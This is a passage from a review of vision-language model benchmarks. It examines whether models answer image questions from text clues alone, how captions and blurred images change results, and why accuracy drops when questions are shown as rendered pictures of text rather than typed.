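Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. It involves testing every model in a comparison without the images, deleting each question that at least one model got right, and then comparing the models on the remaining questions with the images. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, B-Clean kept 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

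B-Clean would delete many questions even from a test with no clues, because three models guessing independently among four options would get at least one correct answer on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions. With five options, the figure is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. So although B-Clean deleted 74% to 77% of each test, that doesn't mean three quarters of the questions were flawed.

The questions left after filtering are also unrepresentative. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. All three models had answered each of these questions wrongly from the text alone. If the wording suggests a wrong answer and the model still chooses it after seeing the image, its score can easily fall below chance. The filter would also keep questions with mistakes in the answer key.

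For these reasons, a B-Clean score doesn't measure how well a model sees, and Asadi and colleagues recommend it only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. The differences between those models can still be small. Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 on the filtered MMMU-Pro by about five questions out of 428.

The same caution applies to the filtered set that Wang and colleagues built. On its 1,000 questions, models scored 5.2% without images, far below chance. The score is probably this low because the filtering removed questions that models had answered correctly, by luck or otherwise.

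Writing better questions is an alternative to deleting bad ones. *NeuroQA* (2026), a test about brain scans, balances its yes and no answers and spreads the correct options evenly across the answer positions. Accuracy without images was 44.6%, only 5.1 points above chance. The equivalent margin was 24 points for MedBookVQA and 27 for M3D-VQA, two other medical tests.

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, found a much sharper drop. They took 540 images from existing tests and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write new questions about them. Without the images, six small open models scored 1% to 9% on the new questions. On the original questions, the same models scored 40% to 69% with the images and 5% to 9% without. An AI judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and scores this low suggest that the models had no list of options to guess from. The models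 were also much weaker than those in the Mirage study. Still, the result shows that VLMs don't always have high mirage scores. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found a similar spread within one study, where adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points across ten subject areas.

### Two exam studies that seem to disagree

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models under various settings on 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration answered 94.8% correctly.

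The odds of a correct answer are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. When the models received the images, their odds on image questions were 0.33 times their odds on text questions. Without the images, this odds ratio was 0.11. For a model that gets 95% of the text questions right, these ratios would mean about 86% on image questions with the images and 68% without them.

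The first ratio compares splits, so part of it may reflect harder questions. The second is more informative about the images. If both ratios cover the same image questions, having the pictures roughly tripled the odds of a correct answer.

Requena and colleagues found that providing the images did not improve ChatGPT's score on a Brazilian undergraduate exam. It answered 159 of 218 image questions correctly (72.9%) with the images and 162 (74.3%) without them. They concluded that its answers depended almost entirely on the text.

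A third condition in their study kept the image and the answer options but removed the description of the case. ChatGPT got 107 questions right (49%) and DeepSeek got 105. Since DeepSeek probably couldn't see pictures, ChatGPT's score is weak evidence that it could interpret them. Both chatbots could have used the answer options and any text extracted from the 59 tables and graphs.

Both results can be true because the studies used different questions and models. A description of a patient's symptoms and test results is often enough for a diagnosis, and exam writers don't always intend the image to be essential. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* notes that the images in an earlier Spanish medical exam "could help or be necessary". Requena and colleagues tested an older ChatGPT model, while the Spanish study used newer models that may be better at reading images.

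The Brazilian study may also have missed a modest benefit from the images. It treated a difference as significant only if the two confidence intervals didn't overlap, which with 218 questions requires a difference of roughly 12 percentage points. The researchers could have detected a smaller effect by checking which answers changed from wrong to right, or the reverse, when the image was present. For example, ChatGPT's net loss of three questions could occur if images helped it on 15 questions and misled it on 18.

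Images can matter more when the text gives less information. *MedRealMM* (2026) tested models on real online medical consultations in China. Adding patients' pictures raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points, in some cases nearly doubling them.

### How shortcuts hide part of the gap

How far text shortcuts shrink the gap in a split comparison depends on how many of the image questions they give away. Suppose a model gets 95% of text questions right, and 50% of the image questions that truly require the image. Suppose also that 40% of the image questions contain enough clues for the model to treat them like text questions and get 95% of those right too. Its overall image accuracy is then

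0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50 = 68%

The measured gap is 27 points, but the gap on questions that need the image is 45. In general, if *s* is the share of image questions that the text gives away,

measured gap = (1 − *s*) × gap on questions that need the image

This assumes that the two kinds of image question are otherwise equally hard and that shortcuts don't raise the score on the text questions. If the correct answer were always the longest option, for example, that would raise scores on both text and image questions. The Saudi radiology exam had no image-withheld control, so *s* is unknown and the true gap could be larger than the measured 30.7 points.

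The mirage score shows how many answers a model could have reached from the text alone. The model may still have used the image when it had one, so the score can't be used directly in place of *s*.

### Whether models use the image when they have it

A model might be able to answer a question from its wording alone and still use the image when it has one. One way to test whether it does is to change the image while keeping the question the same.

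Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, without showing them the X-rays. For the questions about whether a finding was present, they also swapped the X-ray for another patient's. In one version the new X-ray had the same correct answer, and in the other it had the opposite one.

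The open model Qwen3-VL-32B responded to the medical content of X-rays, even though it kept 64.3% of its correct answers when given no X-ray. It changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite answer, compared with 25.7% when the new X-ray had the same answer. It still kept about half of the answers that should have changed.

Other models behaved differently. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question, whatever the image showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers after an opposite-answer swap and 13.6% after a same-answer swap, so the changes depended little on the finding being asked about. Google's Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any of these questions without an X-ray, so its mirage score on them would be zero no matter how many clues the wording contained.

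Training may encourage a model to neglect images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* makes this argument mathematically. The difference in training loss between the best possible model and the best possible model that ignores images equals the amount by which the image improves predictions of the answer, averaged over the training data. If most answers can be guessed from the wording of the question, that difference is tiny, and training does little to encourage the model to use the image.

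Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested images in finer detail by blurring only the part that a question asks about. For the question "Is there a spoon in the image?", software finds the spoon and blurs it. Zhang then measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer have moved:

visual sensitivity = KL(probabilities with the original ‖ probabilities with the blurred region)

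The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Zhang counts an answer as insensitive if the divergence is below 0.05. Across six open models and three tests, 40% to 97% of answers were insensitive. The models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, so the cause lies partly in the questions and pictures.

The 97% figure doesn't mean that models ignore the image 97% of the time. In a check on 200 questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the relevant region left 41.5% of answers nearly unchanged, compared with only 6% for blurring the whole image. The rest of a picture often gives a good hint about the blurred part. The software that finds the relevant region also works poorly on charts and diagrams, and HallusionBench, which is full of them, typically had the highest share of insensitive answers.

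Insensitive answers can also be right. On POPE, which asks whether an object appears in a photo, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 89.5% of the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive, compared with 100% of the fifth where it was most sensitive. On another test, MMVP, the model made fewer errors where it was less sensitive.

Zhang also tested whether information about the blur is lost before it reaches the language model. On 83 insensitive questions, a simple classifier used the vision encoder's output to identify whether the image was blurred, and was right 72% to 79% of the time. The models changed their top answer on only 2% to 11% of the same questions. Zhang concludes that the encoder registers the change but the language model fails to use it. However, the classifier detected blur, not the correct answer, and the answer should stay the same if, for example, a blurred spoon is still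 recognizable.

In a stricter test, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region of each X-ray where radiologists had marked a finding. This changed 17.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers and 29.8% of Gemma-4-26B's, compared with 9.8% and 3.0% when they covered an equally large area in a corner. Both models therefore used the marked region to some extent, but most of their correct answers stayed the same without it. All of these X-rays contained the finding, so a tendency to say yes would have kept many answers correct. Other parts of the X-ray may also have shown signs of the disease.

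In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred whole images step by step in twelve tests. Many predictions stayed the same through every level of blur and still earned credit.

### Replacing the image with a caption

Researchers can replace the picture with a written description instead of removing it. This tests whether the model needs to see the picture or only needs to know what's in it.

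Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, tested eight open VLMs on nine sets of image questions. Another VLM, InternVL3-14B, wrote one short caption for each image, and all eight models received these captions. In about a third of the 72 combinations of model and question set, the model scored at least as high with the caption as with the image.

The result varied with the type of picture. Captions worked well on MMMU, where many questions depend little on the picture. The eight models averaged 46.5% on MMMU with the images and 42.7% with no visual information. Captions worked less well on CLEVR, whose pictures show arrangements of coloured shapes. In one example, the caption described a half-hidden yellow cube as apparently "cylindrical or rounded". A model answered "a cube" when given the picture but "a cylinder" when given only the caption.

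Two features of the study may make captions look better than they otherwise would. On three of the nine tests, the models averaged under 8% even with the images, so similar scores with captions are weak evidence that captions work as well as images. The model that wrote the captions was also larger than several of the models tested, so when a 1-billion-parameter model does better with a caption, the improvement may come from the larger model's ability to interpret images.

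That can't explain every case. On MMMU, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B scored 45.3% with the images and about 57% with captions from the smaller model. It also scored slightly higher with no image than with one. The images seem to have lowered its score, although Fu and colleagues suspect that it also remembered some MMMU material from training.

A text-only model can also do well with good captions. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) replaced the images in a large training set with captions and gave them to a text-only reasoning model. The model scored over 75% when the captions came from VLMs with 32 or 72 billion parameters.

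Captions can also mislead models. *MedReaMM* (2026) tested diagnosis from medical records, images and captions, and models did best with all three. When the researchers kept the correct image but attached a caption from a different patient, models were less accurate than with no caption.

A model that answers at least as accurately from a caption as from the image can handle the content once it is in words. But this comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses when it has to extract the content from the image, because a caption leaves out some details and may spell out others that the model would have missed. Measuring that loss requires a text version with exactly the same information as the image.

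## The same text typed and shown as a picture

Text rendered as an image matches the typed version exactly, whereas a caption doesn't exactly match its image. A researcher draws a typed question word for word onto a blank image and asks a model both versions, which a human reader would find about equally hard. Only the input format changes, so a gap between the two scores can't come from a harder topic or a hard-to-read X-ray, as it can in a medical exam.

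The researcher still has to choose a font, a letter size and a layout, and decide whether to put the instructions in the picture or leave them typed. These choices can change a score by tens of points and probably cause some of the disagreements between studies.

### How much accuracy models lose

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, gives models 1,500 questions from existing tests, both as typed text and as pictures of that text. Of these, 500 come from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and have no accompanying image. The other 1,000 ask about a photo or diagram, which is the same in both versions.

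All 30 models in the main results scored lower on the rendered questions, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Typed | Rendered | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9% | 61.6% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.3% | 50.2% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | 11.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9% | 58.2% | 13.7 |
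| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5% | 28.5% | 31.0 |

When questions are rendered as images, NEO-9B-SFT scores close to the 25.8% that guessing would earn on the multiple-choice items, so it can barely use the rendered text. Size alone doesn't help, since the 241-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model has a wider gap between typed and rendered questions than the 8-billion-parameter one.

Multiple-choice options may hide some of the accuracy lost when text is shown as a picture, because a model that misreads a word can often still pick the sensible option. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on typed and rendered multiple-choice questions (81.9% and 81.3%). There were only 38 questions without options, but it answered 28 of them correctly when they were typed and 19 when they were rendered.

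Newer models still lose some accuracy. *Seeing Isn't Enough* reports that recent models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.6-Flash, lost an average of 2.5 points on MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 7.5 points on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) when the questions were shown as images.

### Whether the answers match

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) introduces REST, a test that measures whether a model's answers agree across formats as well as whether they are correct. Each question comes in three forms: typed, rendered as an image, and part typed, part rendered. The questions come from MMLU, ARC (a school science test) and GSM-Symbolic (a set of arithmetic word problems). The researchers also wrote 150 new simultaneous-equation puzzles, which no model could have seen in training.

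To keep misreading from affecting the results, the researchers left out long questions and complicated formulas. They also had each model transcribe every picture, and the main scores count only questions whose letters and digits the model transcribed perfectly.

None of the 15 models always gave the same answer in all three forms. The share of questions with matching answers ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. A model's answers can often differ between forms even when it has no text-image gap. InternVL3-14B scored 82.9% on typed MMLU questions and 83.0% on rendered ones, but its three answers matched on only 81.7% of the questions.

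Some of this disagreement would probably appear without pictures, because small changes to a typed prompt can also change a model's answer. Van Sprang and colleagues don't compare two typed versions of the same question, so their results don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the pictures.

The harder version, REST+, compares one typed question with ten pictures of it in different fonts, resolutions and colours. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to all 11 versions on 67.6% of the questions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 90.7%, because ten pictures give a model more chances to answer inconsistently. If each picture independently had a 96% chance of matching the typed answer, all ten would match only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰).

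Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models inherently do better with typed text. That holds on average, but their new puzzles support it only modestly. Nine of the 15 models did better on the typed puzzles and six on the rendered ones.

### One model, five ways of asking

Sun and colleagues tested seven models on seven datasets in up to five input modes, making it possible to see where accuracy is lost. One dataset, GSM8K, consists of grade-school math problems. In one, a hiker on a 12-mile trail walks 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second, and the model must work out how fast she has to walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour. She has one hour left for 6 miles, so the answer is 6 miles per hour.

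Given the typed problem, Qwen3-VL-8B worked through these steps and answered 6. Given a picture of the same words, it replied "12" and showed no working. Over all 1,319 problems, its accuracy was as follows:

| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problem and instructions typed | 93.6% |
| Problem and instructions in one picture | 30.7% |
| Problem in a picture, instructions typed | 39.6% |
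| Picture, with a request to transcribe it and then solve the problem in one reply | 56.9% |
| Picture to transcribe, then the transcript alone as a new typed question | 94.8% |

The last result rules out an illegible picture, a vision encoder that loses the words, and arithmetic that is too hard as explanations for this model on this test. In either of the first two cases, the transcript would lack the numbers needed to solve the problem.

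It's less clear what goes wrong when the model answers straight from the picture. The model might read the words less accurately when it doesn't have to write them down. It might read them correctly but skip the intermediate reasoning steps. Or it might not recognize the words until its later layers, too late for its early layers to use them. Feeding the transcript back as typed text would fix any of these problems.

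In the one-reply mode, the model scored 37 points lower than it did on the typed version. If it followed the instruction to write out the problem before solving it, misreading can't easily explain the gap.

Qwen3-VL-8B is an extreme case. When the picture contained everything, InternVL3-8B lost 35 points on the same problems, but the other five models scored about the same as on typed text or slightly better. Two of those five had very low typed scores, with Pixtral-12B at 3.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 19.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84.4% on similar typed problems when van Sprang and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. If a model already skips the working on typed problems, its score has little room to fall when the problems are shown as pictures.

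Where the instructions appear can matter as much as whether the problem is typed or shown as a picture. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when Sun and colleagues put everything in the picture, but 4.5% when they typed the instructions and left the rest in the picture.

### Misreading or skipping the working

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to weak perception. Their best evidence is that the gap widens when the print is hard to read. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, it was 3.1 points overall, but 7.7 on questions in 9-point type and 9.2 on questions in Brush Script, a handwriting font. It nearly disappeared with large letters or standard fonts.

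They also gave two models transcripts from PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a separate text-recognition system, in place of the rendered questions. This cut Qwen3-VL-8B's gap from 6.8 points to 3.1 and InternVL3.5-8B's from 9.1 to 2.4. But a transcript both corrects misreadings and turns the question back into typed text, so either effect could explain the smaller gap.

The remaining 2 or 3 points are more likely due to mistakes or lost formatting in the transcripts than to a deeper difference in how models handle pixels and typed words. Liu and colleagues infer such a difference from the gap, but that doesn't follow, because the models received the question as typed text in this condition.

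Sun and colleagues argue that models can read the pictures but reason less about them. They report that most models wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter when the input was an image. On the grade-school problems, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 122 words per answer for typed problems and 4 for rendered ones. The performance loss was also largest on tasks that most need step-by-step reasoning. On ARC, where the model wrote only 9 words even for typed questions, the gap between its typed and rendered scores was 0.7 points.

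Two interventions also support this argument. Adding a request to think step by step inside the picture raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 30.7% to 87.0%, and retraining the model on its own solutions to the typed problems nearly closed the gap. Still, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully establish the cause.

InternVL3-8B's results can't support the claim that shorter answers cause the gap. It lost 35 points on the grade-school problems when they were shown as pictures, even though its answers were slightly longer for pictures (142 words) than for typed text (131). On MMLU it lost 26 points, even though its answers averaged 122 words for pictures and 5 for typed questions. Sun and colleagues found that it often copied out the MMLU questions before answering, so its long answers did not necessarily contain much reasoning.

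Their evidence from calculation errors is also weaker than it first appears. They sorted 5,245 wrong answers by type, and calculation errors made up 16.7% of mistakes on pictures and 11.1% on typed text. Skipped working would produce such a difference, but so would a different mix of models and tests in the two groups. When they compared errors within the same model and test, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

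#### The link between transcription errors and accuracy

Sun and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's rate of wrong words in its transcripts and its accuracy when answering from them. Across all models and datasets, the correlation was 0.163, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. More transcription errors went with slightly higher accuracy, whereas they should go with lower accuracy if misreading caused the gap.

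However, this is poor evidence against misreading. The calculation combines hard tests with easy ones, and differences in difficulty could easily hide the effect of transcription errors. A model can transcribe a graduate-level chemistry question perfectly and still get it wrong. The accuracy figures also come from the two-pass mode, but the question is why models do badly when they answer directly from the picture.

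Word error rate also counts every wrong word equally. Misreading "the" as "a" rarely matters, but misreading 12 as 72 changes an arithmetic problem.

Sun and colleagues ran a better check on questions in a handwriting font, comparing transcription errors and answers question by question. Two models transcribed 50 questions from each of three tests and got only 0.9% to 6.1% of the words wrong. Questions with more transcription errors did not have significantly more wrong answers in any of the six combinations of model and test. But with 50 questions, a correlation is significant only if its size is at least about 0.28, so the check could have missed a modest effect.

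#### Evidence from the other tests

REST helps test whether misreading and skipped working explain the gap. Its main scores leave out questions that a model transcribed wrongly, and it prompts models to reason step by step whichever form the question takes. If these two causes fully explained the gap, it should mostly disappear under these conditions.

Many models do nearly as well when text is shown as a picture as when it is typed. On arithmetic word problems, the median gap across 15 models was 2.4 points, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 93.6% on typed problems and 93.0% on the same problems rendered as images. But five models lost more than 14 points on the rendered versions, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which fell from 79.4% to 50.5%.

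These five models might have answered without the requested reasoning when given a picture. They might also have read less accurately while solving a problem than while transcribing it, which a perfect transcript can't rule out. Van Sprang and colleagues don't report answer lengths, which would help test whether the models left out the reasoning.

VISTA-Bench can't show whether models skip their working, because its standard prompt asks for a single letter in both versions. This leaves a model without a separate reasoning stage little room to work through the question in either version. Models that do reason before giving the letter tend to have smaller gaps. Among three models that each use about 3 billion parameters to process a token, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost 6.5 points, while the two without "Thinking" in their names lost 10.8 and 15.9. These models differ in many other ways, so the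 comparison is only suggestive.

Both explanations probably hold, but in different cases. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on arithmetic collapses mostly because the model skips its working, while misreading is the simplest explanation for losses on tiny or ornate print. Neither fully explains why some models still lose accuracy in REST.

### Two very different results for GPT-5.2

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 lost only 1.4 points when they rendered the MMLU questions. On the 500 MMLU questions in VISTA-Bench, it lost 13. Three other models appear in both studies:

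| Model | Full MMLU, Sun and colleagues: typed → rendered | Gap | 500 questions, Liu and colleagues: typed → rendered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% → 90.9% | 1.4 | 83.2% → 70.2% | 13.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.0% → 80.7% | 2.2 | 71.2% → 57.6% | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.4% → 71.0% | 7.4 | 68.4% → 58.2% | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.8% → 67.4% | 0.4 | 62.0% → 62.4% | −0.4 |

The typed scores already differ by 6 to 12 points, so the 500 questions are probably harder than MMLU as a whole. Liu and colleagues also ran Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU, using plain 16-point Arial, and found a gap of 7.5 points, almost the same as the 7.4 points in the other study. For this model, the harder questions and less readable print in VISTA-Bench seem to add only about 3 points to the gap. The results for GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B need a further explanation.

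The print in VISTA-Bench is hard to read. Of its 1,500 questions, 562 are in 9-point type and 479 are in Brush Script, and 57% have one or both of these features. At the resolution used, one point equals one pixel, so a line of 9-point type is only about 9 pixels high. Sun and colleagues used plain black type on a canvas of 1280 × 720 pixels.

But print alone would have to do a lot of damage. Suppose GPT-5.2 lost 1.4 points on the easily readable questions, as in the other study, and the 500 questions have the same mix of fonts as the full set. Its gap on the hard-to-read questions would then have to be

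(13.0 − 0.43 × 1.4) / 0.57 ≈ 22 points

That is more than twice what GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost on either 9-point type or Brush Script. GPT-5.2 might be unusually bad at reading small type, but Liu and colleagues don't break down its results by font.

The prompts are another possible cause. Both versions of the VISTA-Bench prompt include an instruction to answer with only a letter. In the MMLU example that Sun and colleagues give, the typed version includes this instruction too, but the picture version omits it and only includes an instruction to put the final answer between two tags. A model shown the picture could therefore write out its working before the tags, which might raise its score on the rendered version and shrink the gap.

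Hidden reasoning could matter even more. Users can set how much GPT-5.2 reasons before it replies, but neither paper states the setting. If one team had reasoning on and the other had it off, they were in effect testing different models.

GPT-5.2 also lost 10 points on VISTA-Bench's perception questions, which ask about things like the style of a painting and need little reasoning. This is some evidence that the problem is reading the text rather than a lack of reasoning. Running the same 500 questions in plain, large type, with the same prompt and a fixed reasoning setting, would show how much of the 13-point loss comes from the typeface and size.

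### Fonts, size and colour

Van Sprang and colleagues found no clear effect of font in REST+. Accuracy for most models varied by less than 2 points between DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font. Sun and colleagues, however, found that changing the font or inverting the colours could change accuracy by up to 38 points, and that handwriting lowered it the most. Of their 60 comparisons with the default style, 38 showed a statistically significant difference.

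Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy while van Sprang and colleagues measured consistency. But the REST+ results also include accuracy for each font, so this can't be the reason.

The filter for correct transcripts explains a little of the difference, because it removed many of the questions on which the font caused trouble. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82.7% in DejaVu Sans and 76.3% in Courier New on all questions, but 84.3% and 83.2% on those it transcribed perfectly. Even without the filter, no model's accuracy varied by anywhere near 38 points.

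The tasks and prompts probably matter more. REST+ uses only MMLU questions, with instructions to reason step by step. Sun and colleagues included arithmetic and programming, and their standard prompts had no such instruction. Without that instruction, a change of font might affect whether a model writes out its working, which could change its score far more than a few misread words would.

Their handwriting results fit this idea. InternVL3-8B misread only 2.2% of the words in 50 handwritten ARC questions but scored 68%, compared with 90% on the full ARC test in the default font. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 48% on 50 handwritten arithmetic problems, compared with 31% on the full set in the default font. If handwriting affected scores only by making words harder to read, it shouldn't have raised the arithmetic score. The samples are small, though, and the 50 arithmetic problems may have been easier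 than average.

Letter size also affects accuracy. On MMLU questions shown as images in 16-point type, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.5% in Arial and 64.5% in Brush Script. In 48-point type, it scored 74.3% and 74.0%, so the font hardly mattered at that size. The much bigger Qwen3.5-397B did as well with images of the questions as with typed text at every size from 9 to 48 points. In 64-point type, it scored about 2 percentage points lower, perhaps because such large letters break the text into many short lines.

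Van Sprang and colleagues also report that coloured text helps, with most models doing better on red or yellow letters than on black. But the difference may come from the questions rather than the colour. Each question appeared in only one of six colours, so about 180 questions were red, and every model saw the same ones in red. The scores for black text appear to cover all 1,085 questions. If the red questions happened to be easy, every model would score higher on red text even if colour had no effect. Showing the same questions in red and black would test whether colour matters.

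### Real documents

Sun and colleagues also used real pages, because black type on a blank canvas is an artificial test. They used QASPER, a dataset of questions about scientific papers, and removed questions that depended on tables or figures. The model received either the extracted text of a whole paper or images of its PDF pages, and GPT-5 judged the answers.

| Model | Extracted text | Page images |
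|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.3% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 64.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 49.4% | 61.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.0% | 54.4% |

All five did better with images. Sun and colleagues suggest that PDF pages resemble the documents that models see in training.

Another of their results casts doubt on this explanation. When they rendered the papers' text in the artificial style, without the original page layout, GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%, 19 points above its score on the typed text. Familiar pages can therefore account for only about 6 points of its 25-point gain. Qwen2.5-VL-32B showed the same pattern, scoring 37.7% on typed text, 71.4% on the artificial pictures and 76.1% on the real pages. Only InternVL3-8B gained nothing from the artificial pictures.

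The gap seems more likely to come from a problem with the typed version, such as text cut short or a prompt that drew poor answers, than from pictures making a long paper so much easier to understand. The published results don't identify such a problem, though. The scoring may also contribute. Word overlap between GPT-5.2's answers and the reference answers rose only from 25.6 to 29.6 out of 100, a much smaller change than in the judge's scores.

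The two-pass mode would have been a useful check, because a model's own transcript of the pages would have served as a second typed version. Sun and colleagues skipped it for these papers because of the computing it required. Without that check, the QASPER results are weak evidence that models understand real pages better than typed text.

Their other real-world test used 100 questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. GPT-5.2 scored 97.5% on typed passages and 94.0% on screenshots, while InternVL3.5-8B fell from 98% to 84%. But Wikipedia's editors had rewritten some passages since the test was created, so some screenshots didn't match the typed text, and some cut off images or tables. When the researchers rendered the original passages as images and typed the instructions, the seven models scored an average of 5.1 points higher than on typed text, and several that had scored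 worse on the screenshots now scored better.

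## The same problem in another notation, or with words replaced by pictures

A model that can transcribe a picture of typed words can turn the problem back into text. Other matched pairs require more than reading. In some, the picture is a chessboard or a diagram of a molecule, with no sentence to copy. In others, a picture replaces a single noun in a typed question.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, ran an early test of this kind on GPT-4V. They drew coloured dots joined by arrows and asked which colour a path would reach after a given number of steps. The text version listed the arrows as rules, in shuffled order. GPT-4V scored only 29% on text and 25% on images. The gap was far larger on grade-school maths problems, where accuracy fell from 96% on text to 54% on images of the same problems. GPT-4V got both versions right or both wrong on 58% of these problems,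 the most that these accuracies allow, which means it solved no problem as an image that it failed as text.

A follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models*, stated the condition that a consistent model should meet:

*M*(*d*, *q*) = *M*(*K*(*d*), *q*)

Here *M* is the model's answer, *d* is the material in one format, *q* is the question, and *K* is a conversion to the other format that keeps everything needed to answer *q*. Finding such a *K* is the main difficulty.

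Also in 2024, Wang, Ming and colleagues presented *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. According to Tang and colleagues, the paper found that VLMs did worse than their text-only counterparts on complex spatial tasks and often made little use of the picture when the text contained clues.

### One chess position in two notations

For SEAM, Tang and colleagues chose four subjects where experts already use both a typed notation and a drawing, and where software can convert one into the other.

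| Subject | Typed version | Picture version | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | FEN, a one-line code for a position | Board diagram | Find the piece attacking two enemy pieces |
| Chemistry | SMILES string | Structural diagram | Count the carbon atoms |
| Music | ABC notation | Sheet music | Count the measures |
| Graph theory | Matrix of 0s and 1s showing which points connect | Points joined by lines | Count the paths between two points |

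Each subject has four tasks of 200 questions, for a total of 3,200 across all subjects, and each question has four options. The prompts for every version include an instruction to reason step by step.

Here is a simple chess position of the kind SEAM uses, in FEN:

`r3b3/2N4k/8/8/8/8/7P/5RK1`

FEN describes the board row by row from the top. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares. The first row has a black rook, three empty squares, a black bishop and three more empty squares. Suppose the question is which white piece attacks two black pieces at once, and the options are the knight, the rook, the king and the pawn. The model has to count through "2N4k" to put the knight (N) in the third column of the second row, then work out that a knight's move, two squares in one direction and one to the side, reaches both the black rook and the black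 bishop.

The two versions hold the same information but require different work. On the board diagram, the pieces are already in place, so the model doesn't have to count anything, but it does have to recognize each piece and identify its exact square.

The table compares five of the 21 models. "Chance" comes from the earlier formula for chance agreement. The last column is the highest agreement those accuracies allow, which is 100 minus the size of the gap.

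| Model | Text | Image | Gap (points) | Agreement | Chance | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7% | 65.3% | 13.4 | 63.0% | 53.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 63.2% | 17.2 | 62.7% | 53.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 82.7% | 57.8% | 24.9 | 57.5% | 50.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7% | 47.5% | 7.2 | 44.7% | 33.9% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 28.9% | 33.0% | −4.1 | 28.7% | 25.4% | 95.9% |

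Self-agreement exceeded chance for all 21 models, but only by 3 to 17 percentage points. GPT-5's agreement was about a third of the way from chance to the maximum. Some subjects are easier than others, and calculating chance agreement separately for each subject raises it to 52.2% for Claude 4.1 Opus, leaving an excess of only 5 points.

### Four subjects, four different gaps

The overall gaps hide very different results in the four subjects:

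| Model | Chess: text → image | Chemistry | Music | Graph theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.0% → 74.6% | 91.0% → 75.8% | 80.6% → 34.3% | 79.1% → 68.4% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80.6% → 71.8% | 94.5% → 85.1% | 58.1% → 34.8% | 97.4% → 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.2% → 58.6% | 57.5% → 55.9% | 42.5% → 34.1% | 64.7% → 41.4% |

In chess, at least 12 of the 21 models did better from an image of the board than from its FEN code. This may have more to do with the code than with how well the models see. A tokenizer may merge two neighbouring pawns, "PP", into one token, which makes squares harder to count. Tang and colleagues tested this by splitting the code into sensible pieces for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but its accuracy barely changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the clearer tokens helped, but that this was cancelled out because the model had never trained on FEN split that way. The experiment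 can't rule out that tokenization doesn't matter.

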